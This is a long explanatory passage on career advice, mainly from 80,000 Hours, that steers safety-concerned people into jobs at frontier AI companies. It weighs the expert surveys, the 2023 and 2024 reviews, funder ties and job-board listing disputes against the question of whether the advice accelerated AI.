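# Career advice that sends safety-concerned people to frontier AI companies, and whether it sped up AI

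## The advice and the question it raises

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Since the 2010s, career advisers, training programmes and online communities have encouraged some "safety-concerned" people to take jobs at these companies. These are people who choose their careers largely because they worry about catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The reasoning is that much of the work of making AI systems safe has to happen inside the companies that build them. Critics reply that the practice has given skilled and motivated staff to the organisations creating the danger, and that dangerous AI may arrive sooner because of it.

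### Who gives the advice, and who hears it

The best-known adviser is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career guides, lists jobs and offers free one-to-one advice. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. Its main text on the subject, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), concludes that "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours kept that verdict when it rewrote the piece in 2024, though events in between had made it more worried about such jobs. It has since narrowed its focus to AI risk, which it described as "taking a bet". Joining a frontier company is only one of the options it offers. Its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* covers careers ranging from technical research and security to advocacy and grantmaking, most of which people can pursue outside frontier companies.

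The set of companies considered frontier changes over time. In 2023, 80,000 Hours named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the leaders. A year later it had added Meta, with Mistral and xAI as contenders. On a newer page, *What should you do next?*, it asks readers whether they work at a frontier company "or expect to soon", and gives SpaceXAI as an example alongside the original three.

Another route is a fellowship, a mentored training programme, usually some months long, that prepares people for work on AI safety or governance. One of the largest is run by MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a nonprofit that says its purpose is to fix a shortage of trained people. MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years when it advertised its summer 2026 round. The twelve-week programme offered a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, and mentors who included staff of Anthropic,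 OpenAI and Google DeepMind. About 2,200 people applied, and MATS made around 120 offers. It now runs three fellowships a year. The companies also run their own programmes. In autumn 2026 Anthropic invited professors, technical founders and senior engineers to apply for a residency of six weeks to six months, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, with no background in machine learning required.

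Much advice also passes between individuals. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) wrote up advice she had received, mostly in one-to-one meetings at an effective altruism conference in Oxford. She posted it on the EA Forum and LessWrong, the two websites where much of this discussion happens, and asked readers to treat it as possibilities to test. The audience for such advice includes newcomers to the field, software engineers considering a switch, established scientists, and people who already work at one of the companies.

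Some of these groups have financial ties to each other and to the companies. The largest funder of 80,000 Hours is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses all this in a note to its article, but Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies.

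### Safety work and capabilities work

Almost every argument on this subject depends on what a person does at the company. Safety work is work that aims to lower the chance of catastrophe, including alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend), security, and policy on risk. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, describes a clear case in which Anthropic was hiring analysts to stop its AI from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

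Capabilities work is research, engineering or business work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful, or to make a company more successful at building them. When MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2024, one listed their current work as "Pretraining team at Anthropic". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Improvements to pretraining make the next model stronger, whatever the motives of the people who made them. Sales work also fits the definition, because revenue from new customers pays for more chips and researchers.

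Many jobs fall in between. Another former fellow in the same survey answered "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which is both. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the written constitution that describes it, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). His motive was safety, but a model with a sound character is probably also a better product. 80,000 Hours called the line between the two kinds of research "extremely fuzzy" in 2023, and added that people have a poor record of predicting which research will help safety.

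### Three reasons to join

The simplest reason to join a frontier company is to do safety work where the models are. According to 80,000 Hours, a safety researcher inside a frontier company may have stronger models, more computing power, better information and better colleagues than one outside. Someone who writes the company's safety procedures can talk to the people who must follow them. And some tasks, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, hardly exist anywhere else. On this view, a person in such a role can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

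Another reason to join is to influence the company. An employee can argue for caution, complain internally, blow the whistle or resign, and a few such people may act as the organisation's "conscience". A more ambitious hope is that a careful leading company will prompt its competitors to be more careful too. 80,000 Hours thinks this has happened at least once. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, a set of commitments about how it would handle more dangerous models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within about a year. If a company is that good an influence, any work that helps it is useful. But that condition is very uncertain, and 80,000 Hours tells readers that the hope of changing a company's culture should be a bonus and probably not a main reason for joining.

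The last reason is career capital, meaning the skills, connections, credentials and reputation that let someone do more good later. 80,000 Hours argues in *Career capital* that it makes sense to invest in yourself early, because most people seem to achieve little in their first couple of jobs and productivity in most fields peaks between 40 and 50. In 2023, it judged that career capital was probably the biggest effect of a junior employee's working at a leading company, bigger than any good or harm the job itself would do. 80,000 Hours cites two people who have since used such experience elsewhere. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, once a policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast.

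Of these reasons, the wish to do safety work justifies taking only a safety job, while career capital can justify almost any job at the company, including one on the pretraining team, because a person learns a great deal there too. But career capital does good only if the person later moves to something useful, still has the same goals, and makes the move early enough for the work to matter. This makes it the reason most exposed to the objection that follows.

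### The objection

Most jobs at a frontier AI company speed up the technology that the joiner fears. The companies exist to build powerful general AI, and competition pushes them to do it quickly. Researchers and engineers contribute directly, while people in sales, fundraising or recruitment contribute by making the company richer and larger. Acceleration means that advanced AI arrives some number of days or months earlier than it otherwise would, which leaves everyone less time to learn how to make it safe. 80,000 Hours, one of the advisers, says that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies probably have this effect, and calls the case against taking them "very powerful".

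Some critics extend the objection to safety jobs. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than humans, and that one more researcher is unlikely to do much to change this. A researcher who did find something important might be bound by an agreement not to share it outside the company. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, admits in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He still asks employees to leave because he thinks safety efforts at the companies are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model.

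Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, reports that many safety researchers he knows see their companies as trapped between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and continuing, which would risk taking part in enormous harm. Benton left for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems.

### From a piece of advice to faster AI

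Whether the advice did this kind of harm depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* illustrates the idea with a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The patient lives but has permanent spinal damage, whereas the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery. The bystander visibly saved a life, yet left the patient worse off than if he had stood back. The effect of taking a job is likewise the difference between the world in which a person takes it and the world in which they don't, including what they would have done instead and what the next candidate would have done in the job.

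A software engineer at a bank reads an article on AI risk and wonders what to do. For the advice to speed up AI through her, it has to lead her to apply to a frontier company when she would otherwise have stayed at the bank, and the company has to hire her. She has to join, immediately or later, a team whose work makes the models stronger or the company more successful. The team has to produce more with her than it would have with the person the company would otherwise have hired. The extra output also has to bring advanced AI forward, which it might not do if the team is short of chips rather than people, or if a rival was about to publish the same idea.

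If any link fails, her effect on the pace of AI progress is zero. More often a link holds only in part, and the fractions multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people who heard the advice now work at frontier companies. If 40 of them would have gone anyway, the advice moved 60. If a third of those do capabilities work, that leaves 20. If the companies could have filled each of those 20 places with someone 80 per cent as productive, the advice added the equivalent of four people. If the replacements would have been only half as productive, it added the equivalent of ten. Both figures are far below 100, and neither measures how many days or months sooner progress came, because that also depends on how much the extra output sped it up.

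The effect is not necessarily tiny, for two reasons. First, the talent pool is small. Wiblin (2026) estimates in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that a few thousand people have the technical know-how to pursue superintelligent AI, so even a modest flow could be a noticeable share. Second, an estimate based on average hires would miss exceptional cases, such as the seven people who left OpenAI in 2021, partly over differences about safety, and started Anthropic, another frontier company.

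Even if every link in the chain holds, the benefits have to be assessed separately. A safety researcher might bring advanced AI forward by an hour and also find the flaw that would have caused a disaster. If a link fails, the person did not speed AI up, but they may have done no good either. Replaceability, the claim that someone else would do the job about as well if you declined it, applies to both harms and benefits. An engineer who excuses her capabilities work because someone else would have done it has to discount her safety work for the same reason. That discount may be smaller, since 80,000 Hours considers many safety roles very hard to fill. The harm from acceleration is also debatable, because if progress slows now while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, it could come in a more sudden burst later, with less time to adapt.

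### Three questions that get run together

Arguments about the advice tend to treat three questions as one: whether safety-concerned people went to frontier AI companies, whether they did capabilities work there, and whether it changed the pace of AI. It is consistent to think that they went, that some of them did capabilities work, and that it hardly changed the pace.

Surveys and staff lists can show where people went, but they cannot show by themselves that the advice sent them there. A person's employer is not enough to establish whether they do capabilities work, and even their own label can mislead. Of the three former fellows who told MATS that they were working on AI capabilities, one was at a start-up incubator, working on what they described as "AI safety-boosting startups". Whether the advice changed the pace of AI is the hardest of the three questions to settle. Nobody can rerun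 the past decade without the advice, so any answer depends on a model of what the companies would have done with somewhat different staff.

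## What career advisers told people about these jobs

80,000 Hours was already suggesting jobs at AI companies before June 2023, when it published a full article on whether people should take them. In that article, it noted that "many of our career reviews" made the suggestion. It thought such a job could be a great step in a career in technical AI safety or AI governance. It had also discussed the companies in its reviews of information security, software engineering, data collection for alignment research and non-technical work. Readers could therefore come across the idea in several reviews without reading a full discussion of the harm the job might do.

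The suggestions followed from an earlier decision to steer people towards AI. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, described that decision in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The organisation grew out of a 2010 talk at Oxford to about two dozen people, and by Todd's account about six of them eventually changed their lives because of it. In 2016 he wrote what he calls a "small call to arms" on AI. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and OpenAI had recently started up. Todd took both as signs that deep learning, the technique behind today's models, would keep producing breakthroughs, while very few people were working on the risks. The rise of the two companies helped convince him that more people should work on AI risk, and 80,000 Hours later suggested both as employers.

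### What eleven experts thought

Before writing the 2023 review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 experts whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to jobs that advance AI capabilities. It chose people whom it considered the best informed and knew to hold a range of views. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their full answers, without their names, in *Anonymous advice*.

Experts 3, 5 and 9 came closest to telling people to stay away from these jobs. Expert 3 argued that bringing forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, leaves less time for the safety work needed beforehand. Suppose somebody will use AGI to destroy everything five years after it is built, and some safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study or ten years with one. Five years with an AGI would be enough for half of the problem, so the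 other half would need ten years of work before AGI arrives. Expert 3 would allow capabilities research only where it follows from alignment work and stays private.

Expert 5 objected most to spreading capabilities, whether by publishing methods, releasing models or making AI companies look profitable, because this draws in more people and money. Expert 5 would accept a job at a company that keeps its research closed and doesn't push the frontier, which rules out the frontier companies. Expert 9 said that a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the field's progress, so a talented person who chooses safety work over capabilities work both slows AI progress and adds to safety. In a single sentence, Expert 7 advised scepticism by default.

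Experts 1, 8 and 10 were more open to capabilities jobs. Expert 1 wished the companies would slow down, but thought that for junior technical staff, the value of the skills they gain probably exceeds the harm of their small contribution. Expert 1 made an exception for fundraising and publicity that creates hype, which can speed AI up a lot and teach little that is useful for safety. Expert 8 thought it helps to have safety-concerned people on ordinary research and engineering teams, because they expected those teams would have to adopt the important safety ideas. They also thought one more researcher hardly matters to capabilities in a field of thousands. Expert 10 said that effective altruists worry too much about speeding AI up, because the effect of one more engineer is usually small and isn't hard to outweigh by helping an organisation do better safety research or by gaining career capital.

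The remaining experts thought the answer depended on the work or the person. Expert 4 saw considerations of similar size on both sides. Expert 4 thought that if AGI comes sooner, fewer companies will be able to build it at the critical moment, which is good, but safety-concerned employees will have had less time to rise to positions of influence. Expert 4 leaned towards approving of capabilities jobs taken to learn skills, as long as the person keeps friends who worry about AI risk, but favoured only very senior jobs for people who want to lobby from the inside.

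Expert 11 thought that the danger depends mostly on whether the first few companies to build transformative AI can deal with each other in good faith and agree on limits. On this view, an employee may advance capabilities if they also build that trust. Expert 11 said that lowering one company's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it by 1 per cent would justify the job, while 0.1 per cent might not. It is hard to see how an employee could measure such a change. Expert 11 partly acknowledged this difficulty by telling people who can't judge such social situations to stay out of capabilities research.

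Expert 6 said people should avoid working on more efficient training of large models, even if they would learn a lot, because it probably brings AGI closer. The exceptions were work that clearly helps alignment or comes with careful safeguards. This contradicts Expert 1, who saw learning a lot as the main reason to go. Expert 2 defended safety research that also improves capabilities, since a complete solution will need some of it.

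Two factual disagreements explain most of this. The first is about how much safety the world loses when AI arrives slightly sooner. Expert 1 said the advice would probably change if a month's progress in capabilities did much more harm than a month's progress in alignment did good. The second is about how much one person matters. Experts 9 and 10 could both be right about this, because a few researchers may contribute enormously while the typical engineer contributes little. If so, Expert 10's reassurance applies least to the most talented candidates, whom the companies most want to hire.

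Because 80,000 Hours chose people partly for their disagreement, the survey is good evidence of which arguments informed people take seriously, but not of how common each view is. Eleven of the 22 people asked replied, and a different 22 might have split differently. Anonymity probably made the replies franker, but it also means readers cannot tell which respondents worked at an AI company or owned shares in one. All eleven were giving opinions about the effects of these jobs, which nobody had measured.

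The survey shaped the advice in the 2023 review. The sentence telling readers to "always assume" that their workplace affects them psychologically came from Expert 1. Expert 10 provided the description of employees as part of an organisation's "conscience" and the tip to spend almost all of one's time doing the job well (Expert 10 said at least 95 per cent), because criticism carries more weight from a high performer. A warning about losing one's concern for safety without ever hearing a good argument against it closely follows Expert 4. All three experts accepted at least some capabilities jobs. The practical guidance therefore came largely from people who thought such jobs could be worth taking, and Experts 3 and 5, who came close to ruling them out, had less influence.

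### The 2023 review

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours judged that advancing AI capabilities was "probably harmful" overall because it leaves less time to reduce the risks. But it thought that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and could do some good. It guessed that it was right to "sometimes recommend" jobs that could harmfully advance capabilities, but said it could easily change its mind.

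In an earlier article, it had asked whether taking a job that causes serious harm might be wrong even when the overall result is good. It was unsure how this applied to capabilities jobs, partly because it also believed that a careful leading company could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe. In many ethical systems, failing to prevent a catastrophe is about as bad as causing one.

It said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", but it did not recommend one over another, for lack of confidence in any ranking. It also listed Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as worth considering, because they too needed people who cared about safety, but said they were probably worse choices for most of its readers.

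A software engineer who read this advice could reasonably conclude that a first job on a capabilities team at one of the three leading companies was acceptable, and perhaps a good idea. This version was in place for fourteen months. If the written advice moved people into capabilities work, this version is a more likely cause than the one that replaced it.

### The 2024 rewrite

Events at OpenAI prompted much of the change in the advice. In autumn 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and replaced the board. In spring 2024 several senior members of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, resigned over a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power but reportedly did not deliver it. The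 company then dissolved the team. It also became known that OpenAI had used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to update the review and published the new version that August.

80,000 Hours' 2024 rewrite was much stricter about jobs outside safety. It recommended "steering clear" of them unless the reader trusted the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome" about it as a force for good. This applied to research on more powerful models, as well as product, marketing, communications, fundraising, human resources, sales and operations. In 2023 80,000 Hours had treated being junior as a reason to think a capabilities job harmless, but now the purpose of the job and the character of the company mattered more.

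The rule still has gaps. Anyone who already admires a company can meet the condition about trust, and people who apply to a company usually think well of it. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours also discussed taking a slightly harmful job for a while to do more good later. It was "wary" of this argument, which people can use to excuse unethical behaviour, and told readers to try hard to gain their skills elsewhere, but it did not rule out the argument entirely.

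80,000 Hours now based its case for joining these companies less on career capital and more on specific safety jobs, and explained in more detail how a whole company might help. A responsible company could speed up safety research by using early AI systems that were powerful but safe. It could also test its own models for danger and warn others credibly, or coordinate with its competitors and even merge with them. These approaches work best for a company at the cutting edge, which has to keep building more powerful AI to stay there. 80,000 Hours called this a tightrope that "seems difficult to walk".

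The case against these jobs was longer than before, and besides acceleration it covered how working at a frontier company can harm a career. Governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company they have to assess. Pay is high and often rewards staying, so some people don't leave when they think they should. 80,000 Hours also rejected the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. Its rule of thumb was to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, though it did not treat the rule as decisive in every case.

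80,000 Hours thought that building larger models sped up AI the most, and that work after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, was less likely to speed it up. Two weeks later, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its improvement in reasoning to reinforcement learning after pretraining. Someone who picked a post-training team to do less harm may therefore have ended up working on a major source of progress.

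### Tests for the person

80,000 Hours thinks people are better suited to these companies if they understand the risks very well, question the effects of their own work, and are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. It says they should also be financially and psychologically ready to quit, which is easier with savings and friends outside the company. It warns readers against talking only to people who earn a living from the company's success.

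80,000 Hours also gives advice on judging the employer. It says managers and colleagues will mostly be honest about why they think their work is good for the world, but they work there because they believe it is, so a candidate who listens only to them gets a biased picture. It considers costly decisions, such as large expenditures or corporate deals, better evidence than statements. It also advises employees to watch for changes to their own job, and says it had heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles try for other roles instead.

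These precautions are sensible, but they rely on candidates to judge themselves. Someone who is easily swayed by colleagues may not know it, and a large salary is a reason to judge oneself leniently. When 80,000 Hours posted the rewrite on the EA Forum, one commenter objected that people would read the summary as permission for anyone who considers themselves smart and moral. He proposed changing the verdict to "it's complicated, but err on the side of not joining", or saying that the job was wrong for 95 per cent of the people who could get it. Another commenter had successfully stood up to a bullying manager at News Corporation when he was 23, and called it the hardest thing he had ever done. A third suggested giving away at least the difference in salary between the frontier job and a lower-paid safety job elsewhere, so that money could not be the hidden motive.

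Commenters also quoted Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent writer on AI, who had attacked the advice on 80,000 Hours' podcast. He approved of joining a team that does real safety work. But he called it "indefensible and insane" for someone who shares his fears to build frontier AI at OpenAI or DeepMind for career capital or influence, when plenty of other companies offer experience with AI. The 2023 review had tolerated jobs much like these. 80,000 Hours conceded most of his point in the rewrite but kept the exception for trusted companies.

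### The advice in 2026

As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours had kept its 2024 text, with small updates. The text still described the leading companies as they stood in summer 2024 and linked to a list of vacancies at frontier companies, a practice that has caused a separate dispute.

In May 2026 Todd published a new version of the 80,000 Hours career guide as a book. The organisation advertised it as completely revised, with a large new section on AI and on how automation should affect career plans. Todd calls the book his "life's work" in Qureshi (2026), *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*. The Cognitive Revolution released its interview with him the day the book came out. When the host asked whether people should go to the frontier companies, his short answer was still that it's complicated.

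His longer answer emphasized self-deception more. He said it is very convenient to conclude that the best way to help the world is a highly paid job at a famous company, so people who conclude this should question their motives. He wanted them to have a concrete plan and a reason it had to happen inside a company. He also suggested writing down in advance what would make them reconsider, and having friends who will call them out.

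Todd thinks that most people should work only where they share the company's mission, because those who don't tend to quit within a couple of years. He pointed to OpenAI, where nearly everyone who was especially concerned about safety has left. But he would also like some safety-concerned people at every leading company, including those whose mission they reject. These aims conflict, because employees who agree with the company will stay longer but are less likely to object when it does something dangerous. Todd thinks a few unusual people can work well at a company they disagree with, but most people should be sceptical that they are among them.

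Todd now gives career capital a little less weight, because the most important period for AI may come soon and leave less time to use new skills, but he argues against ignoring it. If a year of training makes someone 20 per cent more productive, he estimates that they make up for the lost year in roughly four or five years, so the training is worth doing even for someone who plans only five years ahead. He adds that people can often raise their impact by more than that, for example by retraining in machine learning. A longer job taken only for the skills has to raise productivity more. Someone who spends two years of a ten-year period in a capabilities job, and does nothing useful in that time except learn, has to be 25 per cent more productive in the other eight to break even. If the period is only five years, they have to be 67 per cent more productive in the other three. Neither figure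 counts any harm done by the job itself.

In other recent statements, 80,000 Hours has shifted its emphasis without changing the rule. On its page for people who work at a frontier company or expect to soon, it urges them to use their influence now because it "may disappear soon". One of its examples is a group of OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments from it. In November 2026 Wiblin argued that the general public can have an enormous effect on AI, probably larger than that of the AI companies, by making AI a priority for politicians. His argument makes a job inside a company look less like the main way to have influence.

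### The advice not to join at all

The EA Forum post mentioned earlier gives much simpler advice. Several software engineers have asked its author whether to take these jobs, and the author always answers "No". The author says there is no workable alignment plan and argues against the main reasons for joining.

On this account, most safety work at the companies either improves the next product or gives the company an excuse to continue developing AI. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it to make models do what people want, and it made chatbots good enough to sell. 80,000 Hours uses the same example but concludes that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance.

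The author is sceptical of whistleblowing too. A new employee is unlikely to see the most sensitive information, because companies restrict it to senior staff. Whistleblowers usually get only one chance, because the company will then keep them away from sensitive research. They may also wait too long for evidence that convinces outsiders. Steering the company is even harder, because an employee would have to gain influence without adopting the company's outlook, and then push against its financial interests for long enough to make a difference.

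On career capital, the author argues that the companies are so selective in hiring machine-learning researchers that anyone they hire could already do good research elsewhere. This is a fair point about experienced researchers, but it fits less well with newcomers to machine learning, such as those Anthropic's residency accepts, who would presumably learn a great deal. The author also doubts, however, that the companies are good places to learn, given their high turnover and limited mentoring.

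The post recommends policy work and technical research outside the companies instead of these jobs. Its flat answer is easier to follow than the advice from 80,000 Hours, and much harder to rationalize ignoring. But it also turns away people whose work might help under almost any assumptions, such as someone who prevents thieves from stealing a model's weights. 80,000 Hours guesses that this job is useful however irresponsible the company is, and the post's arguments about research and influence don't really address it. Bengio's appeal to leave is the equivalent advice for people who already work at the companies.

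### The funder's ties to Anthropic

80,000 Hours has a conflict of interest in giving this advice, and it has disclosed more of it over time. In the 2023 version of the advice on LessWrong, it linked to an article by Holden Karnofsky about what AI companies can do to reduce risks, and noted that he co-founded its largest funder. By August 2024, it had also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that she had equity in the company.

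Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that he started in January 2025 as a member of the technical staff, working on the company's responsible scaling policy. He had previously sat on OpenAI's board. Harvard's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, listed the same job in May 2026 and added that he works on preparing for highly advanced AI more broadly. In September 2026, the disclosure in the 80,000 Hours review still described him as the funder's co-founder and Amodei's husband, and did not mention that he worked for Anthropic.

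80,000 Hours was open about his job. Its long interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* introduced him as "Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky". In it, he argued that AI safety now offers many well-defined projects that people can start on. But a reader who relies on the footnote alone would miss the most direct tie, which is that Karnofsky now helps design Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the review's main example of a company improving its competitors' behaviour.

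Williams sees such ties as a reason to doubt that effective altruism can restrain the industry. They don't show that the money changed this advice, which became stricter between 2023 and 2024 while the marriage and the funding were both in place. The ties could still have biased it in subtler ways. The review describes OpenAI's failings at length but lists no comparable episode at Anthropic. It also reports that AI Lab Watch, a site that rated the companies on safety, put Anthropic first. This may have been a fair account of the companies in 2024, but it is also the one that would suit Anthropic best. Under the review's rule, a reader who trusts a company enough may take any job there, including one that makes its models more powerful.

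## How job boards, fellowships and norms bring people in

After reading a career article, the software engineer at the bank still has to find a vacancy, apply for it and persuade a company to hire her. A job board can show her the vacancy, and a fellowship can give the company a reason to choose her. Friends who already work at the company can do both.

### From first contact to application

80,000 Hours reaches people through articles, podcasts, videos and free books. According to its own review (80,000 Hours, 2025), it also spent $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, then cut back because the ads weren't attracting promising users cheaply enough.

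Some of the people 80,000 Hours reaches ask for a free advising call, in which an adviser may suggest jobs or make introductions. In 2024, it received 9,444 applications for advising and held 1,317 calls. It also runs a job board that is open to everyone. It published 5,498 vacancies there in 2024, three times as many as in 2020, and users clicked on them 961,519 times. Users can go straight from a listing to the employer's own page without talking to an adviser who might question their plans.

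Staff choose the listings by regularly checking the vacancy pages of organisations they know and taking suggestions from experts, colleagues and the public. A job qualifies if it could help someone work on a problem that 80,000 Hours prioritises, or build career capital for doing so later. According to 80,000 Hours, staff normally spend less than a minute on each job when they know the organisation and the type of role. That gives them time to read the title and main duties, but hardly enough to find out what the team does.

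The 80,000 Hours job board is most useful to people in the first decade of their careers. Most of its AI vacancies ask for one to nine years of experience, according to *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (80,000 Hours, 2025), and employers often don't advertise senior jobs publicly. In July 2026 the board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (80,000 Hours, 2026) gives faster AI progress as the reason, and adds that about 88 per cent of users since the previous year had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI.

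Other boards reuse these choices. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Opportunities Board, which began with internships and other early-career openings and now includes full-time jobs (CEA, *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*). Most of its listings come from 80,000 Hours and another career adviser, Probably Good. In late 2026 the board listed a job at OpenAI, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*. CEA labelled it "Direct high impact on an important cause" and included no warning about the company. Someone who sees the same job on two boards may think two organisations have assessed it, when one has copied the other.

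80,000 Hours also gives employers lists of candidates for jobs in AI safety and governance, so an employer can approach someone who has never seen the vacancy. It has collected names partly through surveys of people who want to work on these problems. It shared the results of one survey with more than 150 organisations and individuals, according to its *Fill out this census of everyone interested*.

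### The dispute over listing these companies

In May 2023 a forum user, Remmelt, emailed staff at 80,000 Hours to object to the OpenAI and Anthropic jobs on its job board. Some had no obvious connection to safety, such as IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic. He also complained that the listings didn't warn applicants about the companies' behaviour. Staff removed one engineering job, which looked more focused on capabilities than the version they had first seen, and otherwise referred him to their articles. When he explained what he thought the articles missed, they largely stopped replying. He gave this account in a comment on a later post by Raemon (2024), *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*.

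Remmelt made his objections public in February 2024. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 career review, replied that working at these companies could be the best step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". He called this the core reason for listing the jobs. So although staff admitted to occasional mistakes, they had listed non-safety jobs on purpose, mainly for the career capital the jobs were supposed to provide.

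That July, after the resignations and the row over OpenAI's exit agreements, Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. He accepted that some people might do good there if they had a specific plan and could keep their own judgement under pressure. But he thought such people were rare, and that a job board mostly reaches people who know little about the company. He objected less to the long career review, because it at least took readers through the decision. He thought OpenAI should have to win back trust by making sacrifices, such as Altman's departure.

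Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative, and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise the work that matters most for safety. About a month earlier, he had restricted OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work. He thought security work was worth doing even at a reckless company, and that safety researchers could do important work there even if they had little power.

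Barnes described the jobs he had dropped as "more tangentially safety-related". Remmelt objected, correctly, that this left out part of the old policy. He quoted a statement from five months earlier in which Hilton had openly defended listing jobs outside safety.

Raemon then asked how Barnes would recognise a job that was about safety in name only. He gave the example of a research job on OpenAI's Alignment Science team, which he thought was 60 per cent likely to be mainly a capabilities job. The advertisement asked for people who wanted to "push the frontiers" of what language models can do. Barnes relied on the team's stated purpose, which was to make AI systems follow human intentions even when people can no longer supervise them directly, and he didn't expect that description to be a plain lie. He said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research for about a year,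 or changed its goal to focus less on safety.

These tests are easy to apply but slow, so a new employee could spend a year on product work before a team failed one. A team could also pass by publishing a few safety papers while most of its members worked on something else. Raemon thought OpenAI's broken promise of computing power should already have made Barnes trust the company's descriptions less. He added that a company can sincerely believe its work helps safety and still be wrong.

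### Whether a listing is an endorsement

Barnes said that 80,000 Hours did not think of the board as endorsing organisations. It currently says a listing means "we endorse the role, not the organisation". Jeff Kaufman, a commenter, defended the distinction, arguing that the right person in the right job can do a lot of good at a harmful organisation.

Other replies to Raemon suggest that readers don't reliably make this distinction. Yonatan Cale said that he and others had regularly treated the board as a concrete path to doing good, even though it had always carried disclaimers. Another commenter supported the policy on OpenAI but worried that readers would assume the company's other jobs were good too, an assumption he said would be reasonable for most employers on the board. Owen Cotton-Barratt said he would be surprised if fewer than a tenth of the board's users saw a listing as some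 endorsement of the employer. Nobody produced a survey, so the evidence is the impressions of a few experienced forum users. Newcomers seem more likely to misread a listing because they know less about the companies.

A safety research job is also hard to endorse without judging the employer. A commenter called Rebecca pointed out that whoever takes the job can do it well only if the company provides what the work needs, which OpenAI had reportedly failed to do for its Superalignment team. Separating the job from the employer works better for security jobs, because the company has its own commercial reasons to support them. Barnes accurately described what 80,000 Hours meant by listing a job, but readers could still interpret the listing differently.

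He accepted that implied endorsement might be a problem and changed the notice on OpenAI's listings twice. In July he added that 80,000 Hours did not necessarily recommend other jobs there. In August he replaced "recommend" with "post" for the listed jobs, changed "considerations" about working at a frontier company to "concerns about doing harm", and mentioned concerns about OpenAI's treatment of staff. Between these changes, one commenter looked for the disclaimer and couldn't find it. Oliver Habryka had proposed a much harsher notice that compared working at OpenAI to working for a large tobacco company in the hope of making it less harmful.

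In late 2026 the board listed 39 jobs at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI, and 80,000 Hours marked all three companies' listings as safety, policy and security roles only. No other employer had more than 17 jobs in the counts shown, although the three companies are also far larger than most of the nonprofits on the list. On a separate page, *OpenAI*, 80,000 Hours warns that it does "not recommend almost any roles" at the company, and invites anyone who gets an offer to ask for advice. This is close to the opposite of the policy Hilton defended. Someone who uses the board today can still end up in capabilities work, but only if a job description misleads her, she applies for a different job at the company, or her work changes after she joins.

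### How a fellowship leads to an offer

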